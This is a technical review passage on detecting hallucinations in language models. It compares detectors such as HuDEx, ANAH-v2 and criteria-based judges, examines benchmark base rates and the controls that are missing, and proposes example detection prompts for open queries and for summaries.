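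If the risk scores of hallucinated and clean items follow normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.704 corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 65% on a balanced set. HuDEx reached 77.9%. The two detectors differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but one would expect such a gap if HuDEx had learned something specific to HaluEval from its questions and dialogues.

There is also evidence that style isn't the whole explanation. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tuned DeBERTa, a small model often used for classification, on HaluEval and then tested it with the background text removed. F1 on summaries fell from 0.96 to 0.73, while F1 on questions fell by only about 1%. If ChatGPT's style were enough to identify the false summaries, removing the documents should have lowered F1 only slightly. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar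 input format, but DeBERTa probably used the documents. With the documents present, its accuracy on summaries was 94.0%, 16 points above HuDEx, so training on questions and dialogues seems to be a poor substitute for training on summaries.

HuDEx may not have seen the documents. Lee and colleagues say that the summarisation set lacks background knowledge and that they used the prompt for tasks without it. The user's request in that prompt may have included the document, but they don't say so. Without the document, HuDEx could not have checked faithfulness, and its 77.9% would have to come from style and general plausibility.

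The general queries are a cleaner test of transfer, because ChatGPT wrote every response and people labelled them. The closest training set is FactCHD, which also pairs queries with ChatGPT's responses and supplies no evidence. HuDEx's accuracy was 70.3% on FactCHD and 72.6% on the general queries, so it showed no obvious drop, although the two sets define hallucination differently and probably have different base rates.

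### Why the order reverses

Lee and colleagues don't report the number of items or the class balance for either unseen set. If they used all 5,000 general queries, all three models fall below the majority baseline of 80.46%.

Lee and colleagues attribute HuDEx's weaker result to the complexity of the general responses. A difference in base rates could also explain it. Suppose that the base rates are 50% for the summaries and 19.54% for the general queries, and that each detector catches the same share of hallucinations and clears the same share of clean items on both sets. The earlier accuracy formula then gives one equation per set for each detector, and solving each pair gives the rates below.

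| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Clean items cleared | Accuracy on summaries | Accuracy on general queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuDEx | 87% | 69% | 77.9% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59% | 80% | 69.55% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 88% | 61.9% | 78.0% |

On these assumptions, the detectors behave the same on summaries and open queries, yet their order reverses. HuDEx flags many items as hallucinated, which helps when half of them are and hurts when only a fifth are, while GPT-4o flags few. HuDEx would have the best balanced accuracy on both sets.

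Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the fit proves nothing by itself. But the rates for GPT-4o are realistic. In *KnowHalu*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for GPT-4, an earlier model, on 1,000 HaluEval summaries, half of them hallucinated. GPT-4 detected 43% of the hallucinations and correctly accepted 83% of the correct summaries, for an accuracy of 63.0%. At the general set's base rate, the same two rates would give an accuracy of about 75%. This is a 12-point rise with no change in ability, compared with GPT-4o's rise of 16 points.

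The real rates on general queries could be quite different, because larger models know more facts and should have an advantage when there is no text to check. Lee and colleagues could settle whether the reversal reflects knowledge or a tendency to say "hallucination" by reporting recall separately for hallucinated and clean responses.

### Controls that are missing

Several other comparisons would show what HuDEx learned.

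- Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt and no tuning. Without it, the effect of training can't be separated from the ability of the base model. Chen and colleagues did run this control on FactCHD, where tuning raised Llama 2 7B's F1 from 5.8 to 74.7.
- HuDEx trained without the two HaluEval sets, then tested on HaluEval's summaries. A large drop would mean that the summary score depended on the shared benchmark.
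- Summaries from another dataset, preferably with errors that models made unprompted.
- A rule based on length or word choice, fitted to the training data and applied to the same summaries. This would show how far surface features carry over.
- Sample sizes and error bars. With 5,000 general queries, the 5.4-point gap between GPT-4o and HuDEx would be far too large for chance. With 500, it would be about twice its standard error.

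### ANAH-v2, trained outside HaluEval

*ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier detector that avoids the shared benchmark. It is a tuned version of InternLM2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and it labels each sentence of an answer. The detector first checks whether the sentence contains a checkable fact. It then extracts the relevant points from a reference document and uses them to classify the sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Contradicted and unverifiable sentences both count as hallucinated.

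Gu and colleagues first trained the detector on 12,188 sentences with human-checked labels. This version then labelled answers from 13 more models, generating 32 annotations for each input and keeping the most common verdict. Gu and colleagues trained a second version on the enlarged data, used it to label answers on new topics, and trained a third. By then the dataset had 822,520 sentences. Unlike HaluEval's false answers, the errors in this dataset came from many models, which had not been asked to make them.

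Gu and colleagues tested each version on HaluEval's questions and on HalluQA, a Chinese benchmark, without further training. The detector judged a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, so the tests were balanced.

| Detector | HaluEval questions | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2, first version | 79.85% | 91.74% |
| ANAH-v2, second version | 81.24% | 92.63% |
| ANAH-v2, third version | 81.54% | 94.44% |
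| GPT-4 | 65.05% | 62.81% |

This result is better evidence of transfer than HuDEx's summary score, because both the benchmark and the way its errors arose were new to the detector. The first version already achieved most of the HaluEval score, and training on 67 times as many sentences added less than two points. The method of comparing a sentence with extracted evidence therefore probably mattered more than the amount of data.

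The 16-point lead over GPT-4 on HaluEval is an unfair comparison because ANAH-v2 had the reference text, while GPT-4 judged the answers from memory. Gu and colleagues took GPT-4's score from Zhang and colleagues, who ran that test. Zhang and colleagues' own method, KnowHalu, is a fairer comparison. It breaks each question into steps and checks the answer against evidence for each step. With HaluEval's passages and another 7-billion-parameter model, Starling-7B, it scored 80.70%. That score comes from 2,000 answers and has a random error of about 0.9 points, so the two methods are effectively tied.

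### What the reference text hides

ANAH-v2 needs a reference document, so Gu and colleagues left out HaluEval's general queries and every HalluQA item without a textual reference. They don't say how many of HalluQA's 450 questions remained. According to HalluQA's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, its builders wrote the right and wrong answers and added supporting evidence. The relevant text had therefore been found before the detector ran.

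Finding the source text is a large part of the task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced HaluEval's passages with ones their system retrieved from Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 80.70% to 72.30% with Starling-7B and from 80.30% to 72.05% with GPT-3.5. These drops understate the problem for open queries, because HaluEval's questions were built from Wikipedia pages and the answers are sure to be there, whereas an open query, such as one about a nonexistent bookstore, may have no answer to retrieve.

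The detector's rules also fail when the evidence is missing, because they count a factual sentence with no support in the reference as unverifiable, and therefore as hallucinated. ANAH-v2 would probably flag nearly every factual sentence, true or false, if it were given an empty or irrelevant document. Its accuracy on HaluEval doesn't measure how often that would happen in use.

Gu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters. They used ANAH-v2 to estimate how often 13 models hallucinated when answering with and without a reference document. The lowest rate was 5.33% with the document and 47.17% without it. ANAH-v2 could check the answers given without a document only because the researchers had generated each question from one, which the detector still had.

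## How to prompt a detector when the task supplies no background knowledge

ANAH-v2 needs a reference text, which chatbot users rarely provide. A general model with a detection prompt will give a verdict without a reference text, but it can only check the facts against what it already knows, and some prompts don't include an instruction to do so.

### The parts of a detection prompt

A detection prompt has up to five parts. The role gives the model a persona, the definition specifies what counts as hallucination, and the evidence field holds any text to check the output against. The steps give the order of work, and the output format specifies how to present the verdict.

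The table compares two prompts that lack background knowledge, one by Li and colleagues for HaluEval's questions and one by Lee and colleagues for HuDEx.

| Part | HaluEval, questions | HuDEx, no background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "an answer judge" | a hallucination expert with a PhD and over 15 years' experience |
| Definition | "non-factual or hallucinated information", with four patterns of error | "incorrect or unsupported information" |
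| Evidence | none, only a mention of "world knowledge" | the conversation and the user's request |
| Steps | none, but worked examples for each pattern | four steps |
| Output | "Yes" or "No" | a verdict with an explanation |

HaluEval's prompt directs the model to use world knowledge, which in practice means its memory. However, one of the four patterns covers answers that the model can't infer "from the knowledge", but the prompt has no knowledge field. ChatGPT therefore had to decide whether an answer followed from a text it had not received. The pattern probably came from the instruction for writing the false answers, which did include the text. Li and colleagues print no detection prompt for general queries, so the definition of hallucination used for those scores is unknown.

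### HuDEx's two lists of steps

Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest personas and chose the hallucination expert. They used this persona for every task but changed the steps depending on whether the task supplied background knowledge.

| With background knowledge | Without background knowledge |
|---|---|
| Review the background knowledge for relevant facts. | (no such step) |
| Identify the key elements of the content. | Identify the key elements of the conversation. |
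| Compare the response with the background facts, the conversation or the request. | Compare the response with the conversation and the request. |
| Judge whether the response fits the facts and the request, or contains unsupported information. | Judge whether the response fits the request and is logically consistent. |
| Give a verdict and explain it. | Give a verdict and explain it. |

The shorter list omits the opening step and leaves the facts out of the comparison. It also replaces the search for unsupported information with a check for logical consistency. None of the remaining steps involves checking whether anything in the response is true.

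If a user asks when the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the chatbot wrongly replies "in 2021", a model that followed the four steps literally would pass the reply, because it answers the request and doesn't contradict itself. The model would also pass the description of Storyhouse, the nonexistent bookstore.

Lee and colleagues intend the model to use its own knowledge in such cases, and they describe the printed steps as brief examples, so the full prompt may include that instruction. The persona also mentions incorrect information, which could be enough to make a capable model check facts. HuDEx was also trained on FactCHD to judge answers without evidence, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B had to infer from the prompt what to check.

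Lee and colleagues use the shorter list for HaluEval's summaries, which is harder to defend because those summaries have source articles. Even if the user's request included the article, the steps have the detector check only whether the summary fits the request and is consistent. A summary that adds an invented detail can pass both checks.

The unsuitable prompt probably lowered the summary scores of all three models, and it may have hurt the two general models most, since they depend entirely on the prompt. Part of HuDEx's lead on summaries could therefore come from the prompt. Lee and colleagues could check this by rerunning the test with the five-step list and with the article as background knowledge.

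### Adding the missing evidence

The most direct remedy is to retrieve relevant text and put it in the prompt, so that the detector has a source to check the output against. Li and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT in 2023, along with two other changes. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | General queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 86.22 |
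| With facts from Wikipedia | 76.83 | 73.80 | not tested | 90.73 |
| With reasoning before the verdict | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 | 86.50 |
| With a correct example for contrast | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 | not tested |

Retrieval helped most on questions, with a gain of 14 points compared with 4.5 on general queries. But the plain prompt made far fewer errors on general queries to begin with. Retrieval removed a similar share of the plain prompt's errors in both cases, 38% on questions and 33% on general queries. On dialogue it removed only 5%.

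Li and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge doesn't easily expose the usual errors in dialogue, in which ChatGPT had replaced one name with another. That seems odd for some of these errors, since a page about *The Dark Knight* would show that Steven Spielberg didn't direct it. Poor retrieval could also explain the small gain, but the paper gives few details of how the retrieval worked.

ChatGPT's two plain scores on general queries, 79.44% and 86.22%, differ by more than the gain from retrieval, and the difference is unexplained. The gain is probably real if the plain and retrieval runs used the same settings, but if they didn't, some of it could come from whatever changed between the two plain runs.

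One of HaluEval's general queries shows why a detector's memory is often not enough. ChatGPT stated that India's economy grew by 4.8% in 1998 and China's by 9.3%, but the World Bank figures that Li and colleagues retrieved were 6.2% and 7.8%. ChatGPT's numbers look reasonable, and few models would remember the right ones precisely enough to detect the error. In the same response, ChatGPT dated the signing of the US Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776, a mistake the detector could easily make too, although most delegates signed on August 2.

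### Judges without a reference answer

If retrieval isn't possible, the verdict depends on the judge model's own knowledge. *No Free Labels*, a study of LLM judges, tested this with 1,200 human-labelled responses, including answers to a new set of finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, the judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving the judges human-written reference answers greatly improved their agreement with the human labels.

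One question in the dataset asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership in another company. It resembles an open user query because a good answer is long and could take many forms. A judge that doesn't know the accounting rules can tell whether the answer is clear and coherent, but not whether it is right.

A judge catches fewer errors when its gaps in knowledge overlap with the generator's. Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and the judge doesn't know the answers to 200 of the 1,000. If the two groups of questions are unrelated, the judge lacks the knowledge to catch about 40 of the errors. If they are the same questions, it lacks the knowledge to catch any of the errors. The judge would answer 80% of the questions correctly in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it is as a detector.

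A statistical correction can't fully make up for a weak judge either. Researchers can label a small sample by hand and use it to correct the bias in many automatic verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to estimates of a model's overall performance, not to how well a detector can judge a single answer.

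Guidance that falls short of a full answer can also help. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, an LLM judge's scores correlated with expert grades at 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. These grades measure overall quality, not hallucination alone. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the quality scores, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Rubrics are hard to supply for open queries because nobody knows in advance which one the next question will need.

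A judge that has the reference answer may still grade better if it also sees the question. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared automatic grades with human ones on 330 answers. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the reference answer, strictly agreed with the human grades on 165 answers without the question and 179 with it. That gain is small, and some of it could be luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same information, agreed on 227, so the choice of judge mattered more than including the question.

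A judge without references may also rely on the wrong cues. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes authority bias, a tendency of LLM judges to favour answers with citations, even fabricated ones. This is especially bad in a hallucination detector, because fabricated citations are among the errors it should catch.

### Reasoning and contrast

Asking for reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects in Li and colleagues' tests. ChatGPT's score rose 2.7 points on summaries but fell 3.0 on questions and 1.0 on dialogue. It rose 0.28 points on general queries, or 14 responses out of 5,000, which could easily be chance.

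Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with summaries because a model can use logic to find contradictions with the document. Their prompts fit this explanation. The summary prompt included the document, so extra steps gave the model more chances to compare the summary with it. The question prompt had no evidence, so extra steps could only build on information already in the model, including errors. These results come from a 2023 chat model, however, and many current models reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

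Giving ChatGPT the correct output as well did much more harm. Li and colleagues did this to test whether it could tell the correct version from the hallucinated one, and accuracy fell by 13 points on questions, 9 on summaries and 4 on dialogue. They attribute the drop to the close similarity between the two versions.

The paper doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT had to choose between the two versions or judge one with the other as a guide. If it had to choose, the scores of about 49% on questions and summaries might come from a tendency to pick the version in a certain position, which would give about 50%. Similarity between the versions is a less convincing explanation for the questions, because the false answers are usually much longer than the correct ones. In any case, contrast isn't available for a new user query because it requires a correct answer to show the model, and anyone who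 had one could use it as a reference.

### A definition for each task

SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval-2024 workshop, asked many teams to detect hallucinations in the same set of outputs from models that defined words, translated sentences or paraphrased them. Most items include a source and an acceptable target output, so SHROOM is closer to a grounded task than to open queries. It is still useful here because two teams report how they worded their definitions of hallucination and how well those definitions worked.

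Allen, Polat and Groth (2024), in *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, built a prompt from three descriptions: the generator's task, a matching role for the judge model, and a definition of hallucination that was worded the same for every task. The role was, for example, a lexicographer for definitions or a translator for translations. They ran the judge several times and used the share of "hallucination" verdicts as the estimated probability of hallucination.

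They also added examples to the prompt without using human labels. GPT-4 first judged 64 unlabelled items for each task from the instructions alone. An algorithm then chose examples for the final prompt on which GPT-4's repeated judgements agreed. With one example per label, this system reached 82.9% accuracy on outputs from undisclosed models and placed fourth in that track. The winner reached 84.7% and the organisers' baseline 69.7%.

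Allen and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt one after another, using GPT-3.5. Removing the generated examples improved accuracy, though the estimated probabilities matched the human ones slightly less well. Removing the task description and the role made little difference. Removing the definition of hallucination clearly hurt performance.

This is good evidence for including a definition, but the definition was removed last, after the examples, task description and role, so its effect might be smaller in a complete prompt. The result for examples is also limited, because a model labelled them and presumably got some wrong. Examples labelled correctly by people could still help.

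No prompt could have reached perfect accuracy on these data, because the human labellers often disagreed. The GPT-4 system matched the labellers on 92.9% of the validation items where they were unanimous, but matched the majority on only 62.1% of those where they split three to two.

Bhamidipati, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Maha Bhaashya at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, turned the definitions into a test that needs no prompt. For the word-definition task, they counted an output as hallucinated if the target did not follow from it. For translations and paraphrases, they did so unless the output and the source followed from each other. Small models trained on natural language inference could then run these checks.

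The best accuracy was 78% in one track and 61% in the other. The abstract gives the higher figure for the track that names the generating model, but the results tables give it for the track that does not. The tables are probably right, since they contain the detailed scores. They also show that the weaker track went wrong on paraphrases, where all four inference models scored between 20.8% and 22.4%, compared with 69% to 77% in the other track. Four different models are unlikely to fail so similarly by chance. Giving nearly the same answer to every paraphrase would explain it, perhaps because an input field was missing or misplaced.

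### Scoring explicit criteria

Another approach is to have the judge break its verdict into parts. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that receives only a question and an answer, without retrieved text or access to the generator's internals.

Their prompt lists five general criteria, which are factual accuracy, logical consistency, accurate use of language, social fairness and correct timing. Each has a description of what deserves a high or low score. The judge chooses specific criteria for the case at hand, gives them weights that add up to 100%, and produces an overall score from 1 (severe hallucination) to 10 (none). With *m* criteria, weights *w* and scores *s*, the intended total is

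score = *w*₁ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ × *s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ × *s*ₘ

In one example, the judge scores the answer "Norway" to the question of where the 1948 Winter Olympics took place. It weights factual grounding at 60%, and time and precision at 20% each. It recalls that the Games were in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and gives the answer a total score of 1.

That total doesn't quite follow from the formula. A weighted average can equal 1 only if every criterion scores 1, but the judge found no problem with timing. The required output includes the overall score but not the separate ones, so the judge seems to estimate the total instead of calculating it. The criteria may still improve its judgment, but the weights don't reliably explain its score.

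The prompt also requires the judge to check facts against scientific consensus, historical records or authoritative sources, but supplies none of them. The judge could correct the Olympics answer because it had learned about St. Moritz in training. Because social fairness is also a criterion, a true answer could lose points for its tone.

Yang and colleagues then trained the judge, a model called Qwen-2.5-7B. They took questions with known reference answers and had another model write nine answers to each. BLEURT, a program that compares the meaning of two texts, measured how similar each answer was to the reference. They converted the similarity to a label from 1 to 10 and rewarded the judge for predicting it:

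label = 10 × similarity, rounded down, with a minimum of 1

reward = 1 − |score − label| / 9

If the similarity is 0.37, for example, the label is 3. If the judge gives the answer a 7, its reward is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. An unreadable output gets no reward. The judge writes several evaluations for each answer, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

This approach needs reference answers during training but no human labels of hallucination. The "zero-source" restriction applies only when the detector is in use. The table shows the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA.

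| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain self-evaluation | 56.1% |
| Criteria prompt, before training | 66.5% |
| Criteria prompt, after training | 86.3% |

The first 10 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the criteria, could also come from a change of judge, because the generator assesses its own answer in plain self-evaluation, whereas Qwen receives the criteria prompt. Running both prompts on Qwen would separate the two effects. Training added nearly 20 points, about twice as much as the change of prompt and judge together.

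Even the gain from training needs some caution, because the main tests used the same measure to train the judge and to evaluate it. An answer counted as hallucinated if its BLEURT similarity to the reference was 0.5 or less. With these labels, the trained judge's AUROC was almost 8 points higher than that of SAPLMA, an older detector that uses the generator's internal states. When Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, grade the answers for both training and testing, the judge scored 80.4% and SAPLMA 80.0%.

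The trained judge often worked on answers from models it had not been trained on. After training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, it scored between 78.9% and 93.4% on six other models' answers to questions from the same dataset. Transfer was less reliable on CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage. A judge trained on Llama-3.1-8B's CoQA answers scored only 60.8% on Qwen-2.5-14B's.

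The TriviaQA judge lost most of its advantage on longer text. When Yang and colleagues applied it to Wikipedia articles that a model had continued, it scored 74.4%. Perplexity, which needs no training and measures how low a probability the generator assigned to its own words, scored 74.2%. Replies to general queries are also often longer than trivia answers, so the 86.3% is probably too high an estimate for them.

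### Fields that appear only when they are filled

HaluEval's question prompt mentions knowledge that it doesn't supply, and HuDEx treats summaries as if they had no source. Both problems come from a mismatch between the instructions and the available text. OpenHalDet, by Li and colleagues (a different Li from HaluEval's), has a data format that can help to prevent such mismatches. It stores every item in seven fields:

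- the type of task
- the instruction
- any context
- the main question
- any answer options
- correct reference answers
- known wrong answers

The task type determines which fields the software prints. For a summary, it prints the source under the label "Document". For question answering with a passage, it prints the passage under "Context". For a trivia question without a passage, it prints neither. The model that labels the test data receives the reference answers, but the detector doesn't receive them for the item it is judging.

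The labels and instructions then match the text that is present. Li and colleagues don't compare this format with a looser one, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Its main benefit is that evidence can't be left out of the detector's prompt because someone manually miscategorized the task.

One prompt format asks a model for its confidence in an answer as a number from 0 to 1. Another asks whether the answer is correct, and the detector uses the probability the model gives to a negative verdict. In a comparison of the two on question answering, the verdict prompt had the higher AUROC for all four models in the main tests, by between 3 and 15 points. On RAGTruth, where the generator works from supplied text, the confidence prompt was better for three of the four. The verdict prompt also requires access to the model's output probabilities, which some commercial models don't offer.

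### A prompt for a general query

A prompt for open queries should define hallucination and explicitly ask the detector to check the facts. The prompt below contains no generated examples, and its role is short because roles made little difference in SHROOM. The line for search results appears only if a search has found something. The prompt is an illustration, and its accuracy is untested.

> You are checking a chatbot's answer for false claims.
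>
> The answer is hallucinated if it makes at least one false claim about the world. Ignore opinions, style and anything clearly presented as fiction.
>
> User's request: {request}
>
> Search results: {search results}
>
> Answer to check: {answer}
>
> Steps:
>
> 1. List the factual claims in the answer. Include the claim that each person, place or work it names exists.
> 2. For each claim, write what you know about the subject from memory or from any search results above.
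> 3. Mark the claim true, false or unknown. Do not mark it true just because it sounds plausible or has a citation.
>
> End with one word. Write HALLUCINATED if any claim is false. Write UNKNOWN if no claim is false but at least one is unknown. Otherwise write CLEAN.

One general query in HaluEval asks ChatGPT to "retrieve the oldest photo of a cat". ChatGPT replies that there is no definitive answer, but suggests "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which it says is a daguerreotype (an early type of photograph) that Antoine Claudet took in 1840. It adds that the cat is sitting on a table and looking at the camera. The human labellers marked the response as hallucinated and picked out the sentence about the title, photographer and date.

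A detector that follows HuDEx's four steps would probably not flag this response, because the user wants an old photo of a cat, and the response names one and contains no contradictions.

The prompt above first separates the response's claims: the picture exists, it has this title, Claudet took it, he took it in 1840, and it shows a cat with a blue ribbon. The judge may remember that Claudet was a real photographer who made daguerreotypes around that time. This makes the story more plausible but doesn't show that the picture exists. The blue ribbon is a reason for doubt because daguerreotypes don't record colour, though someone could have tinted the picture or named it from memory.

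A careful judge would therefore mark the picture's existence as unknown, and the final verdict would be UNKNOWN. HaluEval counts unverifiable content as hallucination, so a test on this dataset should count UNKNOWN as a hallucination, though a detector meant to flag only false claims should not. If the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", the judge would have to guess, and its guesses would be indistinguishable from its informed answers.

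A search might help. If it finds a catalogue entry for the picture, the judge can check the details against it. If it finds nothing, the picture is less likely to exist, but an obscure photograph might be missing from the results, so someone still has to decide how much an empty search should count.

### A prompt for a summary

A summary needs different instructions because the detector should check it only against the source document. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark based on US company filings, has three LLM judges assess answers strictly against a supplied reference or context and instructs them not to use outside knowledge or speculate. The prompt below applies the same rule to summaries.

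> You are checking whether a document supports a summary.
>
> Definition: The summary is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the document does not support. Do not use outside knowledge, even to accept a claim that you know is true.
>
> Document: {document}
>
> Summary to check: {summary}
>
> Steps:
>
> 1. List the claims in the summary.
> 2. For each claim, quote the part of the document that supports or contradicts it. If there is none, write "none".
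> 3. Mark the claim supported, contradicted or absent.
>
> End with one word. Write HALLUCINATED if any claim is contradicted or absent. Otherwise write CLEAN.

This prompt has no UNKNOWN option, because a claim that the document doesn't mention counts as hallucinated under the definition. A judge that followed the prompt would flag both of HaluEval's summaries about the neglected chameleon, because they mention Cardiff and the article doesn't.

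The same rule makes the prompt useless when the document field is empty, because every claim would be absent from the document and the judge would have to flag every summary that makes one. The software should therefore check for an empty field before it sends the prompt, and report an error if it finds one.

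## How the criterion written into the prompt changes the verdict

A true claim missing from the source text fails under the summary prompt above but would pass under the prompt for open queries. Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki measured how much this difference in definition changes a judge's verdicts. The judges in their study label test data by comparing each answer with a short reference answer. Researchers score detectors against such labels, so a labelling rule that doesn't fit the test's purpose can make a good detector look bad.

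### The two definitions

Both definitions break an answer *a* into claims and compare each claim *c* with the reference *R*. A label of 1 means hallucinated.

faithfulness label = 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *a*, *R* ⊭ *c*

correctness label = 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *a*, *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is specific, checkable and false

Here *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that the reference contradicts the claim, and *R* ⊭ *c* means only that the reference doesn't support it, perhaps because it doesn't cover the subject. Dziri and colleagues define faithfulness in nearly the same way for FaithDial, where a reply must follow logically from at least one of the supplied facts.

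One question in the Helsinki study asks for J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, and the reference answer is "The Catcher in the Rye". The answers below are invented examples of the four possible cases.

| Answer | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | clean | clean |
| *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1951 | hallucinated | clean |
| *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1961 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
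| *Franny and Zooey* | hallucinated | hallucinated |

The definitions disagree only about the answer with the true date. If the reference is accurate, the faithfulness rule flags everything that the correctness rule flags, plus correct answers that add information that the reference lacks. A judge that applied the faithfulness rule perfectly would therefore raise false alarms but miss no hallucinations when scored against correctness labels.

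The correctness formula still depends partly on the reference, because an answer that contradicts the reference gets a label of 1 even if the reference is wrong. The Ebola passage dates the first outbreak to 2014, so an answer with the correct year, 1976, would get a label of 1.

### 900 answers and three prompts

Valjakka and colleagues took 100 questions from TriviaQA, 101 from HotpotQA and 99 from TruthfulQA. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question, which gave 900 answers. One person labelled all of them for factual correctness, first comparing each answer with the reference and searching elsewhere if that didn't settle it. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90.3% of those.

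The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people had a kappa of 0.808, so a judge can't be expected to score much higher than that.

Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers under three prompts, all including the reference answer. The first prompt defines a hallucination as a claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and forbids outside knowledge. The second limits hallucination to claims that contradict the reference, contradict the rest of the answer, or get a specific detail wrong. It states that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference", and ends with a short decision tree. The third adds rules for special cases, such as a reference that says only "I have no comment", but did not consistently improve on the second.

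The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B's answers, of which the human annotator marked 134 as hallucinated and 166 as clean.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses | Kappa, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 110 / 1 | 0.779 | 20 / 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 70 / 3 | 0.756 | 15 / 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 58 / 13 | 0.655 | 23 / 28 |
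| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 27 / 16 | 0.764 | 17 / 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 52 / 14 | 0.591 | 23 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 96 / 12 | 0.483 | 42 / 35 |
| Llama-3-8B (own answers) | 0.370 | 59 / 36 | 0.303 | 13 / 85 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 63% of the answers, when chance alone would give about 47%. With the correctness prompt, it agreed on 89%. It missed 13 hallucinations instead of one, but raised 90 fewer false alarms. The answers, references and judge were the same in both runs.

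With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, for a kappa of 0.021. The prompt told it to flag anything the reference didn't support, and a reference of a few words supports very little, so the high count doesn't show that GPT-5.4 judged poorly. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so nobody knows how well it followed that prompt.

### Why judges read the same prompt differently

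Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 0.052 from the change of prompt, because it already accepted most true additions under the faithfulness prompt. The study doesn't identify the reason, but some judges may rely on their own knowledge over the reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested for that tendency by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. A judge that followed the reference would accept an answer that matched the replacement. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The drop nearly disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's prior belief. This suggests that the judges could do the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

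More forceful instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. So a criterion in the prompt doesn't always determine the verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 may have passed true additions because it knew they were true, but this is a guess, because the experiment included no Claude model and tested references that conflict with a judge's knowledge, whereas the Helsinki references usually just leave things out.

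Llama-3-8B got worse with the correctness prompt on two of the three sets of answers. On Mistral-7B's answers, its false alarms fell from 65 to 2, but its misses rose from 43 to 117 out of 153 hallucinations. Kappa fell from 0.278 to 0.218 on that set, but rose from 0.227 to 0.470 on Gemma-2-9B's answers.

Lack of knowledge probably explains some of the misses. A judge that applies the faithfulness rule can flag an invented date because the reference doesn't mention it, but flagging it under the correctness rule requires knowledge that the date is wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since many of the missed answers presumably contradicted the reference outright. The prompt's repeated warnings against flagging too much may also have pushed a small model towards always answering "clean". Llama-3-8B passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition,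 so it could follow the rule on easy examples.

### Two controls

The correctness prompt is longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so its better results could come from its format. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a short correctness prompt, then ran all four versions on the 900 answers with GPT-5-mini.

| Criterion | Short prompt: kappa | Structured prompt: kappa |
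|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and 0.434 with the structured ones. Adding structure barely changed agreement under the correctness criterion and lowered it under faithfulness. The short correctness prompt contains only a definition and the line "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true," with no decision tree.

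The drop in the faithfulness row may come from the change in wording. The original, "not supported by, or contradicted by", is slightly ambiguous, and the structured version states more clearly that either condition is enough. False alarms rose from 266 to 317, as one would expect if the judge applied the strict rule more consistently.

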